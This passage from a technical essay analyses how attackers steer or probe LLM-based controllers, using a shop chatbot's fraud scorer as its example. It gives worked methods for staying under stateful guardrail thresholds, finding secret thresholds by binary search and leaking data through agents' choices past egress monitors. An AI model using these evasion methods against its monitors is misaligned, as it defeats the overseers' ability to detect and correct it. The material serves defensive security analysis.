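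An artificial scorer shows how much local and global analyses can differ. Suppose one number, u, describes the wording of a message, and u = 0 for the message the shop has just received. The scorer returns a fraud score of 8 when u is between −1 and 1, and a score of 2 everywhere else. Small changes in wording around u = 0 don't affect the score, so a local measure would correctly give a flow of zero. But an attacker who rewrites the message so that u = 3 lowers the score from 8 to 2.

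GIF is more useful for examining messages that have already arrived. Štorek and colleagues report that it caught nearly all harmful flows on three benchmarks of attacks and privacy leaks in AI agents. When a small language model used GIF's findings to make the final decision, the pair did at least as well as GPT-5.5 alone, with as little as 1/81 of the tokens.

### Can a model keep instructions and data apart?

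To rule out any effect of irrelevant wording, a developer would need a guarantee that covers every possible rewrite. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no such guarantee is possible for a model that processes instructions and data together. They define a property called semantic-faithful control, which a model has if any two untrusted texts with the same relevant meaning lead to the same probabilities for security decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or allow a tool. Differences in spelling, formatting or language must not change these probabilities.

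Their argument combines three claims.

The model cannot reliably distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. A token has the same initial embedding whether it comes from the developer or an attacker. If the two kinds of text produce overlapping distributions of internal states, even the best possible classifier of those states will sometimes get the source wrong. When both sources are equally common, its error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A distance of 0.9 would mean an error rate of 5%.

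Untrusted text also enters the calculation that produces the decision. Language models combine information from different tokens through attention, and a model that gave no weight to the user's tokens could not respond to the user.

Finally, training can include only a finite number of the unlimited ways to express a meaning, so correct behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

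Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence inside the model can guarantee semantic-faithful control. This is reasonable if they mean that training examples do not amount to a proof. In their formal proof, they also argue that the property must fail for some pair of texts, but this does not follow, because a model might treat every rewording correctly even if nobody had tested or proved it. Their claim about unlimited rewordings also needs a qualification, because a system that limits message length has a finite number of possible inputs, although far too many to test in practice.

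The evidence on whether internal states overlap is mixed. Pant and colleagues show convincingly that instructions and ordinary text share much of their vocabulary. Across three models' vocabularies, 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. But a model bases its decisions on later states, which depend on context, and they assume that these overlap too. To support this assumption, they measured the distance between the states that system prompts and user messages produced in Llama 3.1 8B. The distance, measured as maximum mean discrepancy, rose from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 in an early layer and was 0.76 in the last.

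They take these values as a sign of substantial overlap, but this measure cannot establish overlap. Two clouds of points can lie close together without sharing any points, and a good enough method could then separate them perfectly. The measurement also compared averages over whole texts, and system prompts differ from users' messages in subject as well as in source.

Pant and colleagues tried to observe a failure themselves, but Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both refused the harmful request in all five types of attack. The attacks changed the length and phrasing of the refusals, which the researchers accept does not strictly violate their property. For actual violations, they cite research from 2023 in which irrelevant additions to a request turned refusals into compliance in several models.

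By its own terms, the argument does not apply to some designs, such as a model that marks each token as trusted or untrusted in a way no user can forge. Pant and colleagues regard such marks as the kind of separation that is needed, and cite ASIDE, a recent design that gives instructions and data different embeddings. However, marking the source of a text only answers their first claim. The marked text still enters the calculation, and training still covers a limited number of rewordings, so a mark alone would not guarantee semantic-faithful control either.

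Another exempt design leaves security decisions to a policy engine outside the model. The shop's threshold code is such an engine, and no rewording can change its rule. But the code acts on scores, and the scorer is a model of the kind the argument covers. Restricting the scorer to a fixed set of outputs does not remove its weaknesses. Wu and Lim (2026) show in *Decision Hijacking* that untrusted text can shift the choices of models with typed outputs.

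The developer therefore has no proof of whether the scorer will resist every rewording, so it is still prudent to assume that an attacker can obtain any permitted score.

Even a scorer with full semantic-faithful control would leave the shop open to a plausible lie. The property requires the scorer to treat messages with the same meaning equally, but a plausible story about a missing parcel does not mean the same as an admission of fraud. The scorer could still give the fraudster a low score, because nothing in the message distinguishes the false story from a true one.

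## Control gained over many turns

A fraudster in the shop's chat can send many messages. If the controller keeps a running total of past scores, each message changes that total as well as the current action, and so affects how the controller treats later messages. Control authority, as defined earlier, covers one message with the previous conversation held fixed, but over a whole conversation the attacker also writes the previous messages.

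Control engineers use the word state for everything a system stores that can affect its later behaviour. If s is the controller's state, z the latest scores and F its update rule, the state after the turn is

s′ = F(s, z).

A state is reachable if some series of permitted scores leads to it from the starting state. If the controller is simple code, a developer can find every reachable state by applying every permitted score to the starting state, then to each new state that results, until no new states appear. A running total between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values. Combined with Gubernaut's 20,301 pairs of scores, that makes about two million cases, which a computer can check in seconds.

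The number of bits an attacker controls per turn is a poor guide to which states they can reach. Suppose each message either leaves a running total unchanged or raises it by 0.01. The attacker controls only one bit per turn, but can raise the total from 0 to a threshold of 0.5 in 50 turns.

### The ceiling on sequences of actions

With k possible actions, n turns allow at most kⁿ sequences of actions, so an attacker's influence over the whole sequence is at most n log₂ k bits. The shop's four actions over ten turns allow 4¹⁰ sequences, or 20 bits. The controller's own rules usually permit far fewer:

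| Rules | Possible sequences over ten turns | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any action can follow any other | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Ending the conversation is final | 88,573 | 16.4 |
| Handing over to staff is final too, and the controller never restores a refund tool it has withdrawn | 121 | 6.9 |

The strictest rules remove more than 99.9% of the sequences, but they still allow the one a fraudster wants, in which the controller leaves the conversation alone ten times. If the $500 refund limit applied to each message instead of the whole conversation, that sequence could cost the shop $5,000.

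### When amounts from successive runs add up

Measuring the information in each run of a program and adding the results can overstate the total, as an example from Clarkson and Schneider shows. Their program takes a binary number u from the attacker and a binary number t from a trusted user. It outputs a 1 in each position where both numbers have a 1, and a 0 elsewhere. The output therefore reveals the digits of u only where t has a 1.

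The attacker chooses u once, at random, and the user runs the program twice. With t = 01, the output reveals the last digit of u, which is 1 bit of contamination. With t = 11, it reveals the last two digits, which would be 2 bits on its own. The total is 2 bits, not 3, because the second output repeats the digit revealed by the first. Clarkson and Schneider account for this by updating the probabilities for u after each run, so the second run adds only 1 bit.

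Likewise, if a shop scores an unchanged product review every night and the scorer has no randomness, the second night's score adds no information. Repeated runs on a fixed text can still provide more information if each extracts something different, as t = 01 followed by t = 10 would, but their total can never exceed what the text contains.

In the chat, the attacker writes a new message every turn, so a fixed text doesn't limit their control. If the controller has no memory and the attacker can make it take any of its four actions each turn, the 2 bits of control per turn add up to 20 bits over ten turns.

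### Gubernaut's running total

Gubernaut's measure of tension, arousal, is a simple kind of memory. With P = I · max(0, −v) as before, the full version of its update rule is

arousal ← clip(arousal + g·P − d).

The clip function replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Sharma withholds the gain g, the decay d and the thresholds, so the figures here use invented values: g = 0.30, d = 0.05, and an arousal threshold of 0.5 for switching to the inhibit posture. The figures also leave out a step that rescales arousal together with the controller's two other state variables. The invented decay is realistic in size, since arousal fell by 0.071 and then 0.080 between successive apologies in the recorded run with GPT-5.5.

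| Provocation P in every message | Change in arousal per turn | Turns from 0 to 0.5 | Turns from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full hostility) | +0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.56 (the insult in the earlier example) | +0.118 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.3 | +0.04 | 13 | 25 |
| 1/6 | 0 | Never | Never |
| 0 | −0.05 | Never | Never |

An attacker who wants to keep the guard low has to hold P at or below d/g, which is 1/6. A message with an intensity of 0.7 and a valence of −0.2 has a P of 0.14, so the attacker could send a thousand of them without raising arousal above 0. The attacker could also send one message with a P of 1, which would raise arousal to 0.25, and then five neutral ones, which would bring it back to 0.

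Clipping arousal at 0 prevents a worse attack. Without it, a hundred neutral messages would lower arousal to −5, and the attacker could then send 20 fully hostile messages before arousal returned to 0. Clipping at 1 limits how long arousal stays high after a long attack.

An attacker may also want to make the controller more restrictive. In a private chat, this mostly harms the attacker's own service, but if several customers share the channel, it can affect them all. Four fully hostile messages take arousal to 1. After that, one such message in every six is enough to keep it between 0.75 and 1, even if everyone else is neutral. If the attacker leaves, it takes 11 neutral messages for arousal to drop below 0.5. Gubernaut's inhibit posture would be a mild penalty for the other customers, but in the shop they might lose the refund tool.

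Gubernaut also has a trigger separate from arousal. It selects the inhibit posture immediately if a message has negative valence and an intensity at or above a fixed threshold. This makes it harder for an attacker to keep the controller unguarded. If the threshold were 0.9, for example, a fully hostile message would cause inhibition on the same turn. The most provocative message that avoids the trigger would have an intensity of 0.89 and a valence of −1, and the third one in a row would take arousal past 0.5.

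But the trigger also makes the guard easier to force up, since one message is enough. That message doesn't have to be very hostile, because the trigger doesn't depend on how negative the valence is. An upset but honest customer who scores 0.9 for intensity and −0.01 for valence would set it off, although P is only 0.009.

An attacker can't reach the recovery posture at the start of a conversation. The two mechanisms together let the attacker reach it in two messages, by setting off the trigger and then continuing in a friendly tone. A count for a single turn would miss this path.

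An attacker who knew the constants and could predict the scores could plan all this in advance, because the same scores always take the controller through the same states. Gubernaut Research presents this predictability as a strength of its released software, which stops a looping AI agent at the fourth turn in every run. The predictability does make the system easier to check.

### Averages and ratios as memory

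A controller without memory will miss some attacks. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define a class of conversations that break a policy as a whole although every turn scores below the single-turn threshold. For example, a user might ask a series of harmless-looking questions whose answers add up to a prohibited procedure. Only a score that takes the history into account can cross its threshold in such conversations. *THRD* (2026), a defence against attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, gives each request a risk score from 1 to 5 and uses it in a later calculation over time instead of treating it as a final decision.

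How a controller combines the scores from each turn determines what a patient attacker can do. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves that a weighted average is unsuitable. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so an attacker who keeps every message under the threshold can go on indefinitely. For example, if every turn scores 0.5, the average is still 0.5 after twenty turns and never reaches a threshold of 0.7.

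Corll's alternative looks for suspicious phrases and scores the conversation as

peak + 0.45 × (share of turns with a suspicious phrase) + bonuses.

The peak is the highest score of any turn. The bonuses apply when there are several types of phrases, when scores rise steadily, or when the user keeps sending nearly the same message. Four turns at 0.5 now score 0.95, which is above the 0.7 at which the system blocks a conversation. In Corll's test, the system caught 534 of 588 attacks and wrongly blocked 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations. Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences in an existing collection, so nobody had written those attacks to defeat the formula.

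Because the formula in Corll's system is public, an attacker could easily work out how to avoid being blocked. A false claim of an administrator's approval has a weight of 0.3. An attacker who makes the claim in every message scores 0.75, and the system blocks the conversation. If one message in eight is harmless, the score is 0.3 + 0.45 × 7/8 = 0.69, and the conversation continues as long as no bonus applies. The ratio gives credit for harmless messages, whereas Gubernaut's clipping at 0 does not. Of the 54 attacks that Corll's system missed, 15 opened with harmless turns that lowered the ratio in this way.

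No form of memory helps if the scores are zero. Corll also tried the formula on two collections of attacks written in innocuous language, and it caught none of the attacks because they contained no suspicious phrases to accumulate.

Better signals can help. Mishra and colleagues track how far a conversation drifts from its original topic, how much sensitive information has built up, and how much more readily the model complies. A weighted sum of the three was a weak detector. It ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one about 60% of the time on machine-paraphrased test conversations, where guessing would give 50%. A small trained model did so 92% of the time on a different set with human-written attacks.

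### Stealthy attacks on industrial plants

Engineers who protect water plants and power grids have long dealt with patient attackers. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a review by Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), defines an attack as stealthy if it never takes the detector's statistic above the alarm threshold. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), measures how much damage such attacks can do.

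Their detectors start from a model of the plant that predicts the next sensor reading. The residual r is the size of the difference between the prediction and the actual reading. A stateless test raises an alarm whenever r reaches a threshold τ. A stateful test also takes account of earlier residuals. The one Urbina and colleagues used is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum:

S ← max(0, S + r − δ).

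It raises an alarm when S exceeds its own threshold τ, then resets S to 0. The constant δ keeps ordinary noise from building up in S. This rule has nearly the same form as Gubernaut's, with r in place of g·P and δ in place of d.

Urbina and colleagues assume that the attacker controls a sensor and knows the model, the test and the thresholds. Against the stateless test, the attacker can falsify the reading by τ at every step. Against CUSUM, the attacker can push S to its threshold once, and after that can falsify the reading by only δ per step. An attacker could do the same to Gubernaut by raising arousal to just under the inhibit threshold and then holding P at 1/6.

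Urbina and colleagues compare detectors by plotting the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. The usual measure, the share of attacks caught, is useless here because a stealthy attack by definition escapes detection. They estimate the time between false alarms by running the detector without attacks and dividing the duration by the number of alarms. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets the attacker cause more deviation. One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

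They tested this on a real water tank in a room-sized treatment plant. The controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1. The attacker makes the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, and succeeds if the real level reaches 1.1 metres by the time the reported level reaches 0.8. With the stateless test, undetected attacks could spill large amounts of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented a spill.

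CUSUM also allowed less deviation than the stateless test on data from a working water utility with more than 100 controllers and in a simulated power grid. The stateless test did better only in the grid simulation, at extremely low thresholds that caused false alarms every few seconds.

Memory slows a stealthy attacker but does not necessarily stop them. In another part of the treatment plant, the attacker tried to push the water's pH below 5, where acid damages the equipment. With CUSUM, this took more than five minutes under the best model of the process and less than three under the others. No model prevented it given enough time.

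Other researchers map the set of states that a stealthy attacker can reach. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2018) measures the size of this set and its distance from dangerous states, and uses both to decide which sensors to secure first. According to *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023), the set stays bounded if the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves, and the attack keeps every residual within fixed limits. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) also considers attackers who set off alarms, but no more often than noise does. When they set off an alarm, the deviation can be as large as they like, so the reachable set has no bound.

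### Where the comparison with conversation breaks down

The water tank's detector can roughly predict the next reading from a physical model, in which the level rises by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the base. A stealthy attacker has to keep the readings close to that prediction, which limits the damage.

No comparable model predicts the intensity of a customer's next message. An honest customer may go from friendly to furious in one turn, or may stay friendly throughout. Gubernaut therefore has no prediction error (residual) to accumulate, so it accumulates the score itself. A long series of friendly scores is equally plausible whether the customer is asking about a parcel or is nine messages into a fraud. The rule resembles CUSUM, but it does not limit how far the scores can be from the truth.

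Damage can also build up more slowly in a physical process than in a chatbot. Urbina and colleagues note that an attacker can do any amount of damage to a physical process, whereas attacks on information systems mostly either succeed or fail. A tank takes many minutes to overflow, which gives a stateful test time to detect the attack, but a chatbot can issue a $500 refund in one reply, before any running total has changed.

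The shop's attacker also influences more than the sensor, because the same message reaches both the scorer and the chatbot. It can lower the fraud score and persuade the chatbot at once. Anand and colleagues note that an attacker who can alter both a plant's sensor readings and the commands to its equipment, and who knows the system fully, is provably undetectable. A customer has less power, but is closer to this case than to an attacker who can falsify only one sensor.

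Finally, if the controller stores its total per conversation, a customer can reset it to 0 by starting a new chat. Storing the total per account makes a reset harder, but a customer who can open new accounts can still do it.

The shop can also measure the time between false alarms, by running its controller on past conversations with honest customers and counting how often it restricts a customer. False alarms matter more here than in a plant where an alarm only alerts an operator, because the shop's controller acts on its own. Urbina and colleagues argue that any automatic response has to be safe under false alarms as well as under attack.

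The shop can measure the other half of the metric in money. One of its records, the total refunded to an account, follows an equation as exact as the tank's. The new total is the previous total plus the latest refund, and the customer's wording can't change that. If software refuses any refund that would take the total above $500, an attacker who keeps every score at zero for a hundred turns still gets no more than $500 from that account.

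## What an attacker learns from the controller's responses

A fraudster who loses the refund tool after one message but keeps it after another has learned something about the shop's fraud threshold. The controller's actions can also reveal private data. Suppose the scorer reads the customer's account file as well as the message. A stranger who has broken into someone else's account sends a harmless message that never removes the refund tool on their own account, but this time the tool disappears. The stranger can infer that the file probably contains something suspicious, such as a dispute over an earlier refund.

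Leakage measures how much someone who observes the result of a decision can learn about a secret, such as the threshold or the contents of the account file. Influence and contamination instead measure the information that flows from an attacker into the decision.

### Two measures of leakage

Let T be the secret and Z what the attacker observes. The usual measure of leakage is the mutual information I(T;Z), the average reduction in the attacker's uncertainty about T. Smith (2009) argues in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that this average is a poor guide to the risk that the attacker guesses the whole secret on the first try.

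Smith measures that danger directly. The vulnerability V(T) is the probability of the secret's most likely value, and so the attacker's best chance with one guess. V(T|Z) is the attacker's average chance after seeing Z. Then

min-entropy leakage = log₂ (V(T|Z) / V(T)).

Each bit of min-entropy leakage doubles the attacker's chance of guessing correctly.

Smith compares two programs that read a secret number. The figures here are for a 64-bit number, with all values equally likely.

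| What the program outputs | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the secret in one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole number if it is divisible by 8, otherwise 1 | 8.17 bits | About 61 bits | About 1 in 8 |
| The last nine bits of the number | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

The program that outputs nine bits leaks slightly more by mutual information, although the other program reveals the entire secret one time in eight. A scorer that reveals everything about a few customers and nothing about the rest could also look acceptable by this measure.

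### What knowing the threshold is worth

An attacker may not need the exact secret. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) lets the analyst choose a gain function g(w, t), which gives the attacker's benefit from guess w when the secret is t. The function can reward a close guess, a correct guess about one part or property of the secret, or success within several tries. The analyst measures leakage by comparing the attacker's best expected gain before and after the observation. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which the gain is 1 for an exact guess and 0 for any other.

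Suppose the shop's threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and that more persuasive messages look more fraudulent. A message with a fraud score of s gets $50 × s out of the chatbot if s is below the threshold, and nothing otherwise. A fraudster who knows only these odds does best with a score of 5, which succeeds half the time and earns $125 on average. Learning whether the threshold is above 5 raises the average to $155, and learning it exactly raises the average to $225.

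If a message with a score of 0 could get the full $500, the fraudster would send it and not need to know the threshold. Keeping a threshold secret therefore helps only against attackers for whom low scores are difficult or costly to get.

### How many replies an attacker needs

A fraudster who can predict the score of each message can find the threshold by binary search. The controller's response to a message that scores 5 shows whether the threshold is above 5. Each later message halves the remaining range, so four messages are always enough for ten possible thresholds.

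A password check and a comparison of sizes both leak one bit by Smith's measure, but guessing a password is a much slower way to find a secret. A wrong password rules out only itself, so k attempts can distinguish at most k + 1 cases, while k comparisons can distinguish 2ᵏ. For ten attempts, that is 11 cases against 1,024. The leakage of a single reply therefore doesn't show how quickly a series of replies will reveal the secret.

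Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a general lower limit on the number of replies. If each reply carries at most I bits about the secret, whatever the attacker asks, then an attacker who wants to be wrong with a probability of at most ε needs

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

replies. For an error of 1%, log₂(1/ε) is 6.64. The attacker then needs at least 67 replies at 0.1 bits each, or 12 at 0.6 bits each. Halving the information in each reply doubles the number.

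The bound assumes that the secret stays the same throughout and that any randomness in a reply is independent of the secret and of earlier replies. It also needs a secret with many possible values, which Kaneko and Baldwin's summary of the result leaves out. Their proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of error to the remaining uncertainty. For K equally likely values, it gives

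N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

At a 1% error, this supports the simpler formula only if K is about 210 or more. For a yes-or-no secret, the simpler formula gives a minimum of seven one-bit replies, although one error-free reply is enough. It also gives seven for the shop's ten possible thresholds, although binary search finds the right one in four. A developer who relied on the formula in these cases would overestimate the protection. For a very large secret, the formula's minimum is valid but far too low. Learning a 128-bit key at 0.1 bits per reply takes at least 1,258 replies, not 67.

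Kaneko and Baldwin compared the formula with attacks on seven language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to extract a hidden system prompt, obtain a harmful answer, or recover text that the developers had tried to make a model forget. The researchers varied what the attacker could see and allowed up to 2,000 queries.

| What the attacker saw | Queries needed, roughly |
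|---|---|
| The answer only | 1,000 |
| The answer and the probabilities of its tokens | 100 |
| The answer and the model's reasoning | A few dozen |

When attacks adapted to earlier replies, doubling the estimated information per reply roughly halved the number of queries needed on all seven models, as the formula predicts. None of these attacks succeeded with fewer queries than the formula's minimum. Attacks that ignored the replies needed far more queries and did not follow this pattern. Output that was less random also leaked less information, so attacks on it took longer.

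Kaneko and Baldwin's methods can underestimate the information, so the trend is better evidence than the exact position of the minimum. The models also replied with free text, which carries far more information than a choice among four actions. The experiments support the idea that attacks need fewer queries when replies are more detailed, but they don't show how many queries an attack on the shop would need. A fraudster may also succeed without learning anything about the threshold if an early message happens to score low enough.

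### Limiting what the attacker sees

The shop could show customers only the action, not the scores. This lowers the information in each reply from as much as 6.92 bits for the pair of scores to at most 2 bits for the action. It also hides partial progress, so a fraudster whose new wording lowers the fraud score from 9 to 8 sees the same action as before and can't tell that the wording helped. But the shop can't hide the most important outcome, which is whether the refund arrived.

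This also leaves honest customers with less explanation, so someone who loses the refund tool by mistake can't find out why or what to correct. The explanations that would help customers most also reveal the most to an attacker. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) studied classifiers that accompany each decision with a counterfactual, the nearest input that would have got the opposite decision. For the shop, this would be a note that the request would have passed with a score of 6. In tests on seven classification tasks, an attacker who received counterfactuals copied the classifier with up to 200 times fewer queries than an established method that used only the decisions.

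If the shop does show scores, it can round them. Reporting the fraud score as low, medium or high instead of a number from 0 to 10 lowers its capacity from 3.46 bits to 1.58, but gives customers a vaguer explanation. Rounding the scores before they reach the controller reduces how much private data they can carry, but it also makes the threshold easier to find because there are fewer places it could be. An attacker needs up to seven messages to find a threshold on a scale with 100 steps, and up to four on a scale with ten.

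Limiting attempts reduces the total information an attacker gets, although each reply still reveals as much as before. Banks rely on this when they block a card after a few wrong PINs. It works less well for protecting a threshold, because the shop would have to stop the fraudster before the fourth message, and many honest customers send more messages than that.

The shop could instead make the first restriction permanent for the account. The fraudster then can't use binary search on one account, because the first message to reach the threshold ends the search. They have to approach the threshold from below, and k messages can distinguish only k + 1 cases, as with a password. But an honest customer who triggers a single false alarm is also restricted permanently. A fraudster with several accounts can still use binary search, since finding the threshold among ten possible values triggers at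 most four restrictions. Other attackers have used far more accounts. Gaikwad cites a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said that three competing laboratories had made about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Randomising the threshold makes each reply less informative. Suppose the controller picks 6, 7 or 8 at random for every message. It then restricts a message that scores 7 two times in three, so one reply to that message reveals little. But a fraudster who can send the message three times has a 70% chance of getting it through at least once, and a message that scores 5 always gets through. Honest customers with identical scores can also get different treatment, which is hard to justify to them.

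Gaikwad analyses a related case in which a fraud filter may answer "review needed" to 30% of requests and its operator has to decide which ones. If the filter chooses them at random, an attacker who already knows the threshold can submit requests just on the accepted side of it and get 70% of them accepted. If the filter chooses the requests closest to the threshold, it accepts none of these, but an attacker who is still searching for the threshold can infer from "review needed" that it is near.

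If the controller sends requests near its threshold to review, an attacker can infer from a review that the request scored close to the threshold. This matters little when the controller uses a single score, because the attacker can find the threshold by binary search on accepted and rejected requests anyway. Choosing reviews at random makes that search only about 43% longer, while 30% of honest customers have to wait for a review. The difference is larger for some classifiers that combine many features. In the worst case, the number of queries needed to copy the classifier with error ε grows in proportion to 1/ε with random reviews, but only to log(1/ε) with reviews near the boundary. A wide review band can also limit how precisely an attacker locates the threshold, although an attacker who finds the band's exact edges could work out the threshold from them.

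The shop has only one fraud score and has to expect that attackers will eventually learn the threshold, so it is better to review the cases near it. The controller could refer anyone with a score of 6 or 7 to a member of staff. Honest customers in that range would wait longer, but a person would decide their cases.

### Why secret thresholds don't last

If all ten possible values of the shop's threshold are equally likely, an attacker needs only 3.32 bits of information to identify it, and less if they can already rule some out. Noise and limits on attempts slow the attacker down, but the attacker can combine replies from many messages and accounts.

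Cryptographers have seen this with timing attacks, in which an attacker infers a secret key from how long a device takes to use it. A common defence, called blinding, mixes a fresh random value into each input so that the attacker can't relate the time to a known message. *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks* (Backes and Köpf, 2008) found that blinding slows the leak but that the attacker eventually gets the complete secret. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) derived tighter limits on the leak, measured in bits of min-entropy. These limits bound the attacker's chance of guessing the key in one try.

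A designer with such a limit can replace a key before too much of it has leaked, but replacing a threshold is much less effective. Any random 128-bit key works as well as any other, while a fraud threshold has to be near the value that best separates fraud from honest requests. If the shop moved the threshold from 7 to 2, it would restrict many honest customers, and at 10 it would miss most fraud. An attacker who knows roughly how such systems work can therefore guess the threshold's range before sending a message.

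Thresholds can also leak through former employees or published code. Gubernaut's unpublished constants are the same in every conversation, so anyone who observes enough conversations can estimate them. Secrecy can delay attackers, but a developer should still work out the worst-case loss from an attacker who knows every threshold.

### Private data in the choice of action

Systems that control information flow can prevent an agent from copying private data into a message. FIDES does this by refusing any tool call that would send data to someone not allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of steps, the private data does not change what reaches a public destination.

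The private data can still determine which steps the agent takes. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a medical file and, if it mentions diabetes, to open a particular public web page about the disease. The page's address comes from the user's request, so the call contains nothing copied from the file. But a person who knows about the request and sees the visit can infer the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues accept that someone who observes the sequence of tool calls may learn a limited amount this way. Their guarantee also doesn't cover what an observer could infer from timing or the length of network packets.

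A stronger property, non-interference, would rule out such inferences by requiring that private data have no effect on what the public can observe. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive because it would effectively stop an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading private data.

The shop's controller has the same weakness whenever its actions depend on private data. In the worst case, the intruder in someone else's account has also injected instructions into the scorer, so that the scores encode the contents of the file. A 16-digit card number in the file holds about 53 bits. At 2 bits per action, the intruder would need at least 27 messages to learn it, or at least 8 if the shop displayed the scores. Rules that make restrictions permanent also limit the leak. Under the strictest rules described earlier, a ten-turn conversation can reveal at most 6.9 bits. A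 simpler remedy is to remove the card number from the file before the scorer reads it.

### How much an agent's choices reveal

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outsider can learn from an AI agent's choices when no message contains private text. The agents researched questions on the web for a user. The outsider ran a website and saw only the requests that reached it.

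In one experiment, the outsider tried to identify which of four topics the agent was looking for. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What the outsider used | Trials with a usable signal | Correct identifications in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Which page the agent chose | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Whether the agent requested a page | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| How many requests it made | 90.2% | 73.5% |
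| The order of its requests | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| How much data it downloaded | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| The timing of its requests | 87.3% | 58.6% |

A choice among four pages and a count of one to four requests can each carry 2 bits in theory, but the choice of page was much easier to interpret. Caching and repeated requests distorted the counts, and network delays distorted the timing. The shop's four actions are like the choice of page because a customer can usually see which action the controller has taken.

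From a series of such choices, the outsider could reconstruct much of what users had asked. Liang and colleagues tested 500 questions on four agents, each running on three models. They scored the reconstructions with F1, which combines the share of recovered concepts that were correct with the share of the question's concepts that the outsider recovered. The average was 0.89 out of 1 over the 94% of runs in which the agent made choices the outsider could interpret.

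Four existing defences, including FIDES, lowered F1 by at most 0.03. They look for private data in outgoing messages, for hidden instructions or for actions unrelated to the user's task, and the agents' requests had none of these.

Liang and colleagues then made the visible requests independent of the user's question. Their defence downloads a fixed amount of material, chosen without using any private information, and lets the agent select what it needs from the local copies. F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The agent has to download pages it will never use, and some information still leaks. The shop could apply the same idea by basing its visible actions only on the customer's messages, or by giving every account the same refund limit. It would then lose any help the file gave in detecting fraud.

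### Measuring what still gets out

Metere (2026) points out in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* that a compromised agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message, so some leakage is unavoidable. Metere therefore aims to make the remaining capacity small and to measure it.

The system checks everything an agent sends. It removes invisible characters, standardises spacing and the order of data fields, and can have a language model rephrase the text to remove any message hidden in the choice of words. For images and audio, it removes fine detail that could hide data, unless a trusted producer has signed the file. To measure how much hidden data still gets through, Metere built 15 programs that hide known bits in text, images, sound, or the size and timing of messages. Other programs try to recover the bits after the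 system has processed the output. The residual capacity is the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits.

The residual capacity fell to zero for every method except one, which encoded data in the average brightness of successive images. The system could limit that channel but could not close it without ruining the pictures. A result of zero means that the system defeated that particular method. Someone could devise a sixteenth, so these measurements do not set an upper limit on what an agent can leak.

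Metere also gives each destination a budget of bits that refills at a fixed rate. The system estimates how much hidden data a suspicious message could carry and subtracts that amount from the budget. When the budget runs out, the system delays or cancels further suspicious messages. Information carried by the timing of messages has to be handled separately. Random delays reduce it, but only a fixed schedule removes it, and a fixed schedule makes every user wait.

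The shop could keep a similar budget for each account, counting 2 bits for every action that depends on private data. With a budget of 10 bits a day, an intruder would need at least six days to extract the 53-bit card number. Once an account had used its budget, the controller would have to ignore the file and decide from the messages alone for the rest of the day. An honest customer with a long problem could use up the budget in five messages.

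## How narrow the channel can be before the controller stops working

If scores let an attacker steer the controller, a developer could send fewer of them. A score that never varies gives the controller no information, but narrowing the channel can hurt performance well before that point. For example, typed values cut the bug-repair agent's successes by a third. Two results from control theory set lower limits on the information a controller needs.

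### How much uncertainty feedback can remove

An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, like a sprinkler on a timer. A closed-loop controller uses feedback, like a sprinkler that checks the soil first. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much the feedback can add. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the controller's own state, which depends on what it has measured. The controller reduces uncertainty by ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and

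ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

ΔH(open) is the largest reduction in uncertainty that any one fixed action can achieve, across all starting distributions. Each bit of information the controller has about the system can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond that.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a later paper by the same authors, gives a short proof. Once the controller has taken its measurement and picked an action, it acts as an open-loop controller on the remaining uncertainty, which is H(X|C) on average. The action can remove at most ΔH(open) of this, so at least H(X|C) − ΔH(open) remains. The total reduction is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH(open), which equals I(X;C) + ΔH(open).

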